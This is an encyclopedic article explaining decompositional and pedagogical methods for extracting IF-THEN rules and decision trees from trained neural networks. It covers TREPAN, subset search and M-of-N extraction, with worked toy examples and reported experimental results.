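# Decompositional and pedagogical methods for explaining neural networks

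## Two ways to explain a trained network

Decompositional and pedagogical methods are two families of techniques for explaining how a trained neural network turns inputs into answers. A decompositional method builds its explanation from the network's internal parts, such as the connection weights or the values that units produce. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It feeds in inputs, records the answers and fits a readable model to the input-answer pairs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. In most of this literature, the explanation is a set of IF-THEN rules or a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on the input that ends in an answer. A rule set or tree that imitates the network is called a surrogate.

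Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the work to Gallant, whose 1988 expert systems used a neural network as their knowledge base and needed some way to explain their inferences. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that activity surged in the 1990s, declined, and has recently revived. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, mentions two of the reasons people want such explanations. In medical diagnosis, users want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they rely on it, and in scientific discovery, a trained model may encode a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed.

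### What a feedforward network computes

Most early extraction methods deal with feedforward networks, in which information moves in one direction, from input to output. The network consists of units in layers. The input units hold the features of the case at hand. Each unit in a later layer takes the values from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total z through an activation function. The resulting value is the unit's activation. For unit i, with weights w, bias b and activation function g:

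activation of i = g(z), where z = (sum over j of w_ij × activation of j) + b_i

Hidden units are the units between the input and output layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs come close to the correct labels on a set of examples. The architecture consists of the kinds of layers, the connections and the activation functions.

Two activation functions matter most here. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Its output is close to 1 for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, so at those extremes it behaves much like an on/off switch. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has an "off" state but no fixed "on" value.

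This arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but the network is still hard to understand. Craven points out that a typical network of his day had hundreds or thousands of parameters, that the effect of one feature often depends on the values of others, and that a hidden unit need not correspond to anything a specialist in the subject would recognise. A single meaningful property may be spread over many hidden units, each of which also contributes to other properties.

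### A network small enough to check by hand

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, use a toy network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. It has two features, colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). They enter the network by one-hot encoding: every possible value gets an input of its own, which is 1 if the tomato has that value and 0 if it does not. So x1 stands for red, x2 for yellow, and y1, y2 and y3 for small, medium and big. There are two hidden units and one output unit:

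n1 = ReLU(4x1 + x2 + y1 + 2y2 + 2y3 − 5)

n2 = ReLU(3x1 + 2x2 + 2y1 + 3y2 + 3y3 − 5)

output = sigmoid(n1 + n2 − 1)

The network classifies a tomato as "ripe" when the output is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when n1 + n2 − 1 is at least 0. For a big red tomato, the total for n1 is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and the total for n2 is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73. For a small red tomato, both totals are 0, so the output unit receives −1, and the sigmoid gives about 0.27. There are only six possible tomatoes, so a table can list the network's output for every one.

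| Colour | Size | n1 | n2 | n1 + n2 − 1 | Output | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | small | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | not ripe |
| red | medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | ripe |
| red | big | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | ripe |
| yellow | small | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | not ripe |
| yellow | medium | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | not ripe |
| yellow | big | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | not ripe |

A rule has the form IF premise THEN class, where the premise is a combination of conditions on the inputs. Lal and Mithal's explanation of the tomato network has two rules and a default:

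- IF colour = red AND size = big THEN ripe
- IF colour = red AND size = medium THEN ripe
- otherwise not ripe

This description omits the hidden units, their weights and the 0.73. The rules describe the network together with the cut-off at 0.5. More generally, Craven says that an extracted rule gives conditions under which the network, combined with the procedure that turns its outputs into a decision, predicts a given class. He also notes that an exact rule set must exist for any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes, because the number of possible inputs is finite. This does not guarantee that a short rule set can be found.

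### The 1995 taxonomy

The names of the families come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. Their scheme, often called the ADT taxonomy, sorts methods by several criteria. Later surveys have mostly used just one of them, translucency, which is the degree to which a method uses the network's internals.

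Decompositional methods are at one end of the range. In the classic form, the method finds rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then combines them into rules that relate the inputs to the final answer. On the tomato network, it would work out when n1 and n2 are each active, and then how the output unit depends on them. A pedagogical method, at the other end, would run tomatoes through the network and generalise from the answers. Each run is called a query, and consists of giving the network one input and recording its output.

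The table shows that the hidden units n1 and n2 have identical activations on all six tomatoes, despite their different weights. Deleting n2 and changing the output to sigmoid(2·n1 − 1) would therefore give exactly the same six outputs. A pedagogical method cannot distinguish the original network from the reduced one with any number of queries. A decompositional method can, because it describes the hidden units, and the original network has two while the reduced one has only one. This difference matters only if the person asking cares about the mechanism and not just the answers.

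Andrews and his co-authors called a method eclectic if it uses knowledge of the network's architecture or weights to help a symbolic learning algorithm, which produces rules or trees. One example, DEDEC (1994), is described in Duch's *Understanding the data*. It uses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance, selects clusters of cases on the important inputs, and passes those clusters to an ordinary rule learner.

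Of the remaining criteria, expressive power concerns the form of the rules, which can be plain AND/OR conditions, "at least two of these three conditions", or fuzzy terms such as "size is large". Portability depends on whether the method needs a particular architecture or a special training procedure. Algorithmic complexity is the amount of computation the method needs. Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Consistency means that rules from different training runs classify the same cases alike. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) later extended the scheme to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops that let them process sequences.

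The idea behind most pedagogical methods appeared a year before the name. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed to treat extraction "not as a search problem, but instead as a learning problem". Earlier methods generated candidate rules and tested each against the network. Some of those tests already used only inputs and outputs. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, as Craven describes it, switched input units on and off and looked at the resulting classification. Craven and Shavlik made the network's own function the thing to be learned, with the network as a teacher that can label any example on demand, so the learning algorithm is not limited to a fixed dataset. The best-known descendant is TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from such queries. Craven and Shavlik (1995) presented it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations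 of Trained Networks*.

Researchers don't apply these labels consistently. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, credit Craven and Shavlik's 1994 paper with introducing the pedagogical approach, but Zhou classifies that paper's algorithm as eclectic. Validity interval analysis, which Thrun (1995) introduced in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, is also hard to classify. It checks a proposed rule by working out, layer by layer, what range of activations each unit could have if the rule's premise holds. Both Zhou and Lal and Mithal call it pedagogical, presumably because its rules link inputs directly to outputs. But it needs the network's weights, which makes it eclectic under El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definition: a method that examines the units and extracts input-to-output rules directly. The disagreement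 is over whether to classify a method by the information it uses, as the definitions at the start of this section do, or by the kind of rule it produces.

Craven's use of "local" and "global" can mislead a modern reader. He calls methods "local" when they extract rules unit by unit and "global" when they describe the network's outputs in terms of its inputs. In current usage, a local explanation covers a single decision, and a global explanation covers the network's whole behaviour.

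### What makes an explanation good

Fidelity is the share of inputs, from a stated set, on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true label, whatever the network's answer. Zhou writes both as formulas. Let X be the test set, N(x) the network's answer to input x, R(x) the answer from the extracted rules, and h(x) the true label. Then:

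fidelity = 1 − Prob{x in X : R(x) ≠ N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x in X : R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Fidelity is calculated without the true labels and accuracy without the network's outputs, so a rule set can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose the tomatoes belong to a variety that turns yellow when ripe, at any size. The rule set above still matches the network on all six tomatoes, so its fidelity is 100%, but its accuracy is one in six because it classifies only the small red tomato correctly. The rule "IF colour = yellow THEN ripe, otherwise not ripe" has perfect accuracy, but its fidelity is one in six, so it is nearly worthless as an explanation of this network.

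The conflict between fidelity and accuracy is milder in real cases, but it remains. Zhou argues that whenever the network misclassifies an input, the extracted rules must either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or avoid it and lose fidelity. Several researchers had reported extracted rules that generalised better than the original network, and Zhou observes that raising such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's level. He concludes that people should ignore fidelity if they want a good readable classifier and ignore accuracy if they want to understand the network. For explanation this seems right, at least as a rule for scoring the surrogate, though the network's own accuracy still matters to anyone deciding whether to use the network.

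The phrase "from a stated set" matters because fidelity depends on which inputs are in the set. The cruder surrogate "IF colour = red THEN ripe, otherwise not ripe" disagrees with the network only on small red tomatoes. On a crate with one tomato of each kind, its fidelity is five in six, or 83%. With the same surrogate and network, fidelity drops to 50% if half the tomatoes are small and red, and rises to 100% if the crate has no small red tomatoes.

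Soundness is stricter and does not depend on a sample. A set of rules is sound if every rule is true of the network on every input the rule covers. Craven tests a single rule by fixing the inputs that its premise mentions and letting the others take any value. The rule is valid if the network's output never changes. For example, "IF colour = red THEN ripe" fails because size can still change the output, while "IF colour = red AND size = big THEN ripe" passes.

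That second rule gives no answer for the other five tomatoes, so it is not complete. Extracted rules are complete if they determine the network's answer for every possible input. Together, the two rules and the default are sound and complete, and any rule set with both properties has 100% fidelity on every test set. A rule set can also have 100% fidelity on a particular test set without having both properties, as the crate without small red tomatoes shows. Some authors use the word more loosely. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, for example, define completeness as the proportion of input examples that the rules cover.

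Comprehensibility is how easily a person can read the explanation. Researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Copying the table out as six rules takes twelve conditions. Lal and Mithal's version has two rules with four conditions, plus the default. If the language permits "not", one rule is enough: IF colour = red AND size is not small THEN ripe. All three have perfect fidelity, but the first is the least comprehensible. Counting is a crude measure because it treats a condition on colour and a condition on some obscure combination of inputs as equally easy to read.

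### The usual claim

The standard view, as Lal and Mithal state it, is that decompositional methods have higher fidelity but poorer comprehensibility than pedagogical ones, and that they rely on a specific architecture, down to the choice of activation function. Ras and colleagues add that the pedagogical approach is inherently model-agnostic, meaning it works on anything that accepts an input and returns an answer. Decompositional methods have higher fidelity because the weights contain everything there is to know about the network's behaviour, whereas queries reveal only how it responds to the inputs tried. They depend on the architecture because a weight cannot be interpreted without knowing what the unit does with it, so a procedure for reading weights has to change when the units change.

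This generalisation may hold more often than not, but it is a doubtful guide to any particular method, and some of the grounds for doubt were already there in the 1990s. A method can read every weight and still misdescribe the network. Craven objected that the unit-by-unit methods of his time treated every hidden unit as an on/off switch, although hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between. A black-box method can be exact if the network is small enough, and six queries are enough to extract sound and complete rules from the tomato network. Exhaustive querying quickly becomes impractical, though, because thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion different inputs.

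The part of the claim about architecture is also open to question. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle listed portability as a separate criterion from translucency, so a method could use a network's internals and still apply to many architectures. Thrun's method may be an example. It needs the weights, but according to Craven it otherwise requires only that the activation functions be continuous and monotonic. The sigmoid meets this condition, and ReLU appears to as well.

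## Explaining a network from its answers to queries

The basic pedagogical procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run each input through the network and record the answer.
3. Fit a readable model, usually a decision tree or a rule set, to the input-answer pairs. The network's answers count as correct, even where they contradict the true labels.
4. Run new inputs through both the network and the surrogate, and measure the surrogate's fidelity.

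The inputs in step 4 have to be new because a large enough tree can reproduce every pair from step 3 and still be wrong on other inputs.

The simplest version queries the network with its own training data. PedC5.0, for example, runs the training examples through the network, replaces each label with the network's answer, and passes the relabelled examples to C5.0, a standard decision-tree learner. C5.0 picks the test that best separates the classes, divides the examples by that test, and repeats the process on each group. The drawback is that each division leaves fewer examples for choosing the next test. If every test divides its examples evenly, 300 examples shrink to about 19 per node after four levels, so any later test is based on very little evidence.

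### When an input is never queried

Suppose the training data for the tomato network contain one tomato of each kind except small red ones. Colour alone separates the network's answers on these five, so the tree learner stops after one split, which classifies red tomatoes as ripe and yellow ones as not ripe. This surrogate differs from the network only on small red tomatoes, so its fidelity is 100% on the five sampled inputs but about 83% on all six possible inputs.

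Step 4 may not catch the mistake. If the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, they include no small red tomatoes either, and the tree scores 100% again. More queries help only if the source can produce a small red tomato. If all six kinds are equally likely, the chance that k random queries all miss it is (5/6)^k, which is 16% for ten queries and 0.4% for thirty.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A grower whose red tomatoes are never small loses nothing by using the shorter tree. If the grower starts planting cherry tomatoes, the tree will misdescribe the network's answer for every red one.

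### How TREPAN works

TREPAN also starts from the relabelled training data, but it generates more inputs when too few examples reach a node. Craven sets a minimum number of inputs for choosing each node's test. If the minimum is 1,000 and only 40 training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates another 960, runs them through the network, and chooses the test using all 1,000.

A generated input has to be one that would reach the node in question. TREPAN therefore collects the tests on the path from the root and draws a value for each feature from the values those tests allow. The draws follow the frequencies in the training data. For a discrete feature, TREPAN counts how often each value occurs. For a continuous feature, it centres a small bell curve on each of the m training values and averages the curves:

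f(x) = (1/m) × sum over j of Normal(x; mean μ_j, standard deviation 1/√m)

Here μ_j is the feature's value in the j-th training example. The curves get narrower as the number of examples grows.

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that are absent from the training data. This solves the problem in the tomato example, where two of the five training tomatoes are red and one is small. A generated tomato is both red and small with probability 2/5 × 1/5, or 8%. With a minimum of 1,000 examples, the network labels about 80 small red tomatoes at the root, and the tree learner learns from them that red doesn't always mean ripe.

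Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the most fidelity to gain, which it estimates as:

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node N, and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. A node that receives 40% of the inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A node that receives 5% and agrees on half scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so it is expanded later. The order matters because the user limits the size of the tree, and growth may stop before every node has been expanded.

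The tests can be m-of-n expressions, which hold when at least m of n listed conditions hold. TREPAN starts from the best single-feature test and tries adding conditions, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. In the thesis version, it scores each candidate by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer. On the six tomatoes, the test "colour = yellow" gains 0.46 bits. Adding "size = small" with m held at 1 gives "at least 1 of {colour = yellow, size = small}", which gains 0.92 bits, the maximum possible. That test picks out exactly the four tomatoes that the network classifies as not ripe, so a single node describes the whole network, whereas a tree with one feature per test needs two nodes.

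M-of-n tests make inputs harder to generate. To satisfy "at least 1 of" several conditions, TREPAN picks a condition at random, favouring the likelier ones, and sets that feature to meet it. It never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path, mainly because, according to Craven, finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests can be computationally hard.

A node becomes a leaf, with no further tests, when the network almost certainly gives the same answer to all the inputs that reach it. If every input so far has had the same answer, the number needed is:

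n = z²(1 − ε)/ε

The tolerance ε is the share of exceptions the user will accept, and z is the value from the normal distribution for the required confidence. With ε at 0.05 and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and n is 52. A leaf can therefore still contain rare exceptions. Growth also stops at the size limit. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* describes another option, which is to set some data aside, measure the tree's fidelity at each stage of its growth, and return the tree from the stage with the highest fidelity.

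### The original experiment

In their 1995 paper, Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs for each split, and its trees could have up to 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain tests). For comparison, they trained C4.5, the predecessor of C5.0, on the true labels. They measured accuracy and fidelity on held-out examples using cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set while the rest is used for training. They used four folds for protein coding and ten for the other problems.

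| Problem | Examples | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

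TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter problem. In his thesis, which covers these four problems and two more, Craven says he chose problems on which networks beat ordinary trees, so the accuracy advantage shouldn't be expected on every problem. Node counts also make TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one m-of-n test can list many conditions. TREPAN's promoter trees averaged 23.8 conditions against 11.2 for C4.5, although its protein-coding trees were still far smaller, at 36 against 155.

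The paper doesn't give the baseline needed to judge its fidelity figures. On promoters, the network is right 90.6% of the time and the C4.5 tree 84.4%. They must therefore both be right, and so agree, on at least 75% of the test examples, even though C4.5 never queried the network. Compared with that minimum, TREPAN's 85.7% is not very impressive. Craven attributes this to the promoter networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 features, which a small tree can't express.

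### Where the queries come from

Craven's thesis also tests TREPAN with individual parts removed or replaced. These runs use at least 10,000 inputs per decision and trees of up to 31 internal nodes, so they are not directly comparable with the table. The two extra problems are predicting stress in English pronunciation and diagnosing faults on telephone lines.

One variant of TREPAN generates no inputs and grows the tree from the relabelled training data alone. It resembles PedC5.0 but keeps TREPAN's m-of-n tests. Its fidelity was clearly lower than the full method's on heart disease, promoters and pronunciation. On heart disease and promoters, the trees often became less faithful as they grew, which suggests that the later splits were fitting chance patterns in a small sample. On protein coding and voting, the variant did about as well as the full method. Craven attributes the protein-coding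 result to the 20,000 examples available, but voting had only 435, so sample size can't be the whole explanation.

On the telephone problem, leaving out the generated inputs raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that problem depend heavily on one another, but TREPAN draws each one separately, so it produced unrealistic combinations. The tree then used its limited size on inputs that rarely occur. Drawing features separately helped in the tomato example, but it helps only when the missing combinations can actually occur.

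As a partial remedy, TREPAN can re-estimate the frequencies at a node from the examples that reach it, which captures some of the dependence between features. In Craven's tests, re-estimating them made almost no difference to fidelity on any of the six problems.

Another variant ignores the frequencies and draws inputs uniformly from the whole input space. Fidelity fell considerably on heart disease, pronunciation and especially telephone faults. But Craven measured fidelity on held-out real examples, so the drop isn't quite an argument against uniform queries. He notes that uniform sampling is reasonable if the description should be equally faithful across the whole input space, which a safety reviewer worried about unusual inputs might want.

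Real inputs without labels are another source, and probably the best one where they exist. The network supplies the answers, so the true labels aren't needed. Craven gives the example of molecular biology, where researchers have many DNA sequences not yet characterised. A simulator can also work if it produces realistic cases.

### How many queries, and which learner

More queries can make each split more reliable. *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) presents ExTree, a later query-based tree extractor whose fidelity and accuracy both rose with the number of generated inputs on an artificial dataset based on a sine curve. But the telephone result shows that extra queries from the wrong distribution can do harm, and only querying every possible input can rule out an exception with certainty.

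The choice of learner limits what the explanation can express. On the promoter task, a TREPAN tree with one m-of-n test was more faithful to the network than much larger trees with one feature per test. Raising the size limit steadily improved fidelity on the pronunciation task but brought little improvement on promoters or telephone faults. A variant that added a whole level at a time had nearly the same fidelity as best-first growth at equal tree sizes, so the main benefit of best-first growth is finer control over where to stop.

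Trees also have a practical advantage over separately extracted rules. Every input ends up at some leaf, so a tree always gives an answer. With separate rules, the inputs that no rule covers yet become harder and harder to find.

None of these choices depends on the network's architecture. In the telephone experiment, TREPAN described groups of twenty networks whose outputs were combined, with more than 10,000 parameters per group on average. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) argues that pedagogical methods suit deep networks because extra hidden layers do not affect the procedure. The same review found that almost all existing methods had been tried only on shallow networks, so this claim was still largely untested in 2016.

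### Evolving a rule set instead of growing a tree

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) replaces the tree learner with an evolutionary search. The search starts with a population of 100 candidate rule sets and runs for 200 generations. It scores each candidate by its fidelity to the network, which Kodavanti and colleagues call accuracy, and produces new candidates by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. The method is unrelated to a 1990s one of the same name.

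The researchers tested the method on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data, using a network with two hidden layers of ReLU units. They trained the network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of each dataset and kept the cases with extreme values for a separate test. As a baseline, they evolved rule sets directly on the true labels. Rules evolved on the network's answers were more accurate in 15 of the 18 comparisons. They suggest that the network smooths out noise in the labels, which would make its answers easier to imitate than the labels themselves.

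Adding a second objective, which rewards rule sets with fewer conditions, produced the clearest gain. On the breast cancer data, the average number of conditions fell from 39–73, depending on the split, to 1.5–2.5. On the diabetes data, it fell from 101–197 to 6–14. Accuracy never dropped by more than 1.3 percentage points and sometimes rose. The rules can be more complex than these counts suggest, because a single condition can compare a power of one feature with another feature.

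The results are harder to judge as explanations, because the tables report accuracy on the true labels and not fidelity. In some cases, the accuracy figures still show that fidelity was limited. The network trained on the middle 80% of the breast cancer data classified 75.9% of the extreme cases correctly, while the rules evolved without the second objective classified 90.9% correctly. The two must have disagreed on at least 15% of those cases, so fidelity there was at most 85%. Kodavanti and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a sign that the rules capture general principles. But someone using the rules to learn how the network classifies unusual patients would be misled about at least one in seven of them.

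They also tried the method without the training data, by drawing random inputs between each feature's minimum and maximum, which the analyst still has to know. Accuracy was lower than with real inputs in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 7.5 points. They attribute this to the rules having to match the network in regions where there was little training data and the network's answers were unreliable. This fits Craven's finding about uniform queries, although he measured fidelity and they measured accuracy.

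Kodavanti and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or heavily skewed data may give the search a signal too uneven to follow, and that results vary between runs because the search is random. The rules give a single class without a probability, and the method does not yet handle images or sequences. They also say the results may depend on the type of network, and call for tests with different depths and activation functions.

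## Reading rules from the weights

The classical decompositional procedure extracts rules for each unit, then combines the rules of neighbouring layers until they relate the network's inputs directly to its output.

The simplest form of the procedure needs yes/no inputs, coded as 1 and 0, and treats every hidden unit as either on (1) or off (0). Each unit is then a logical test. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are present, adds its bias, and is on if the total z is above 0. The most direct way to turn this test into rules is to search for every set of inputs that guarantees the unit is on. Towell and Shavlik call this method SUBSET in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*.

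### Subset search on one unit

Suppose a hidden unit has four yes/no inputs, P, Q, R and S, and this total:

z = 3P + 2Q + 2R − 2S − 3.5

A set of conditions forces the unit on if z stays above 0 whatever values the other inputs take. In the worst case, the other inputs with positive weights are 0 and those with negative weights are 1. The rule "IF P and Q THEN on" fails because the worst case is R = 0 and S = 1, which gives z = 3 + 2 − 2 − 3.5 = −0.5. Adding "not S" to the premise removes the −2, so z is at least 1.5 and the rule holds.

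A shortcut avoids repeating this sum for every set. With no inputs fixed, the lowest possible total is −2 − 3.5 = −5.5. Fixing a condition that helps turn the unit on raises this minimum by the size of the condition's weight, which is 3 for P and 2 each for Q, R and "not S". A set therefore forces the unit on when the sizes of its weights add up to more than 5.5. No pair is enough, because the highest sum for a pair is 5, but any three conditions are.

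| Conditions that force the unit on | Lowest possible z |
|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 1.5 |
| P, Q, not S | 1.5 |
| P, R, not S | 1.5 |
| Q, R, not S | 0.5 |

A rule with all four conditions would also be valid, but these four already cover every input that switches the unit on.

The same search can find the sets that force the unit off. Any two of "not P", "not Q", "not R" and "S" keep z below 0, which makes six off-rules. The method needs these rules whenever the next layer gives this unit a negative weight. Suppose an output unit is on when hidden unit h1 is on and hidden unit h2 is off. To remove h1 and h2 from the description, the method replaces "h1 is on" with each of h1's on-rules and "h2 is off" with each of h2's off-rules. If h1 has four on-rules and h2 has six off-rules, there are 24 combinations to check. Some will contradict themselves, for instance by requiring both S and "not S",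 and the method can delete them.

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, built this two-way search into an algorithm called KT, which finds both confirming and disconfirming rules and works on networks with or without hidden layers. He tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, describes the later 1994 version of KT, which gives each hidden unit a temporary symbol, writes rules for the symbol, and then eliminates the symbols by substitution. It then shortens the rules by dropping conditions until accuracy on the training data changes significantly.

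Fu compared this version with the C4.5 tree learner on three problems. KT was more accurate on the iris data, which involves identifying a flower's species from four measurements, and the two tied on hepatitis prognosis and the diagnosis of an underactive thyroid. Five rules were enough for the irises. Corbett-Clark notes that Fu did not give the number of rules for the two medical problems, so we can learn little from the comparison about how readable the results were.

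The main practical difficulty is the search. Towell and Shavlik say a full subset search is impossible because there are too many combinations, and the usual shortcuts reduce accuracy somewhat. COMBO, a 1996 method by Krishnan that Corbett-Clark also reviews, sorts the weights before searching. In the example above, sorting would rule out every pair after a single sum, because the two largest sizes add up to less than 5.5. COMBO produced four rules for the iris data with the same classification error as the network, but its search is still exhaustive in the worst case.

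### When a hidden unit is only partly on

The rules for the example unit are exactly right about when z is above 0, but they can still be wrong about the network because, as Craven noted, hidden units often take values between off and on.

Suppose the output unit's total is 4h − 3, where h is the activation of the example hidden unit, and the network outputs "yes" when that total is above 0. The on/off reading treats h as 1 whenever the hidden unit is on, which gives a total of 1 and a "yes". For an input with Q and R but neither P nor S, the hidden unit's z is 0.5 and its sigmoid activation is about 0.62. The output unit's total is then 4 × 0.62 − 3, or about −0.5, so the network outputs "no". The extracted rule "IF Q and R and not S THEN yes" is therefore false for this input.

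The rules match the network on the other fifteen inputs, so fidelity over the whole input space is 94%. That is one error for a single hidden unit, and similar errors can build up from layer to layer in a larger network.

If all the hidden unit's weights and its bias were ten times larger, its totals would be at least 5 or at most −5. Its activations would all be above 0.99 or below 0.01, and the on/off reading would give the right answer on all sixteen inputs. Several researchers have therefore tried to train networks whose hidden activations are close to 0 or 1. According to Corbett-Clark, Fu started training with large weights in the input layer. Blasig (1993) added a term to the training objective that pushes as many weights as possible to zero and drives the hidden units towards 0 or 1. Bologna (1996) gave the hidden units a true step function. This made the on/off reading exact for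 those units but ruled out training by gradients, so he had to use simulated annealing, a slower random search.

These remedies require control over how the network is trained, so they don't help an auditor who receives a finished network and has to take its activations as they are. Corbett-Clark describes a method by Taha and Ghosh that partly accounts for this problem by attaching a "certainty factor" to each rule, which indicates how large the unit's output is when the rule applies.

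### The M-of-N method

Under the four on-rules in the table, the unit is on exactly when at least three of P, Q, R and "not S" hold. Towell and Shavlik noticed that subset search often produced repetitive rules like these, so they designed a method that looks for this compact form directly. It treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many of them are present.

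Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe a three-step process for networks that start from existing knowledge: insert the knowledge into a network, refine the network, and extract the refined knowledge. A program called KBANN performs the first step by translating an expert's rules into units and heavily weighted links, so that before training the network gives exactly the same answers as the rules. It also adds links with small weights, which training can strengthen if the rules have left something out. Most units correspond to a named term in the expert's rules, and the extracted rules can reuse those names as long as training hasn't changed what the units stand for.

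After training, the M-of-N method goes through six steps:

1. For each hidden and output unit, group the incoming links that have similar weights. In the experiments, grouping stopped when no two groups were closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Drop the groups that cannot change whether the unit is on or off.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the biases.
5. Write one rule for each unit, using the remaining weights and the new threshold.
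6. Where possible, replace the weights and threshold with "at least M of these N".

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the steps on a unit Z with seven inputs, A to G. Z is on when the weights of the inputs present add up to more than 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights near 6 that average 6.1, and the links from B, D, E and G have weights near 1 that average 1.1.

The four small weights add at most 4 × 1.1 = 4.4, which is never enough to change whether the unit switches on. Adding all four to one large weight gives 10.5, still below 10.9, and two large weights reach 12.2 without them. The method therefore drops B, D, E and G, and the rule becomes "IF 6.1 × (number of A, C and F that are true) > 10.9 THEN Z". Since at least two inputs must be true to exceed 10.9, this simplifies to "IF at least 2 of {A, C, F} THEN Z". Subset search would have needed three separate rules to express this.

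The second check is necessary in general. If the threshold were 10.4, the four small weights would still be too weak to switch the unit on alone, but together with A they would switch it on, so dropping them would change the unit's behaviour.

Step 3 is rarely as clear-cut as in this example. The method usually scans the training examples and drops any group of links that none of them needs to be classified correctly. This makes a decompositional method depend on data and gives it the same weakness as fitting a tree to the network's answers on its training examples. The rules will omit any group of links that matters only for inputs missing from the training data.

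Steps 2 and 4 also change the network before the rules are extracted, since averaging alters the weights and retraining alters the biases to suit units that are fully on or off. Corbett-Clark objects that nobody has measured the effect of these changes, so there is no guaranteed relationship between the explanation and the original network. The objection seems right. The final rules may describe the altered network well, but the user has to test whether they also fit the original.

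### What the M-of-N experiments found

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on recognising promoters and on finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The experts' initial rules correctly classified only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples. The researchers ran ten-fold cross-validation eleven times on each problem.

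On test examples, the M-of-N rules were at least as accurate as the networks. They were more accurate than the rules from subset search on both problems, with 99.5% confidence. The subset rules were significantly less accurate than the networks. On the promoter problem, the M-of-N rules did better on test examples than EITHER, a program that edits the expert's rules directly without a network, although EITHER did slightly better on the training examples.

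The method reduced the promoter network's roughly 3,000 links to nine rules. The expert's rules required exact matches with certain DNA sequences, while the extracted rules accept partial matches. The network had also learned to ignore a large part of the expert's rules. EITHER dropped the same part, which suggests that the change reflects the data rather than a quirk of the extraction method.

Four of the nine rules are still weighted sums, so the count makes the set look simpler than it is. One of them multiplies the number of matches to each of four DNA patterns by weights between 0.5 and 4.0, adds or subtracts the results, and checks whether the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky", though much easier to follow than the network.

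The comparison measures accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the rules and the network gave the same answer. In earlier tests, the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both problems, which is possible only if the two sometimes disagreed. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes some overfitting, meaning patterns the network learned from accidents in its training data. As evidence, they note that the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for the rules than for the networks. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks improved and the rules' advantage was no longer significant. If they are right, the rules gain accuracy by leaving out some of the network's behaviour.

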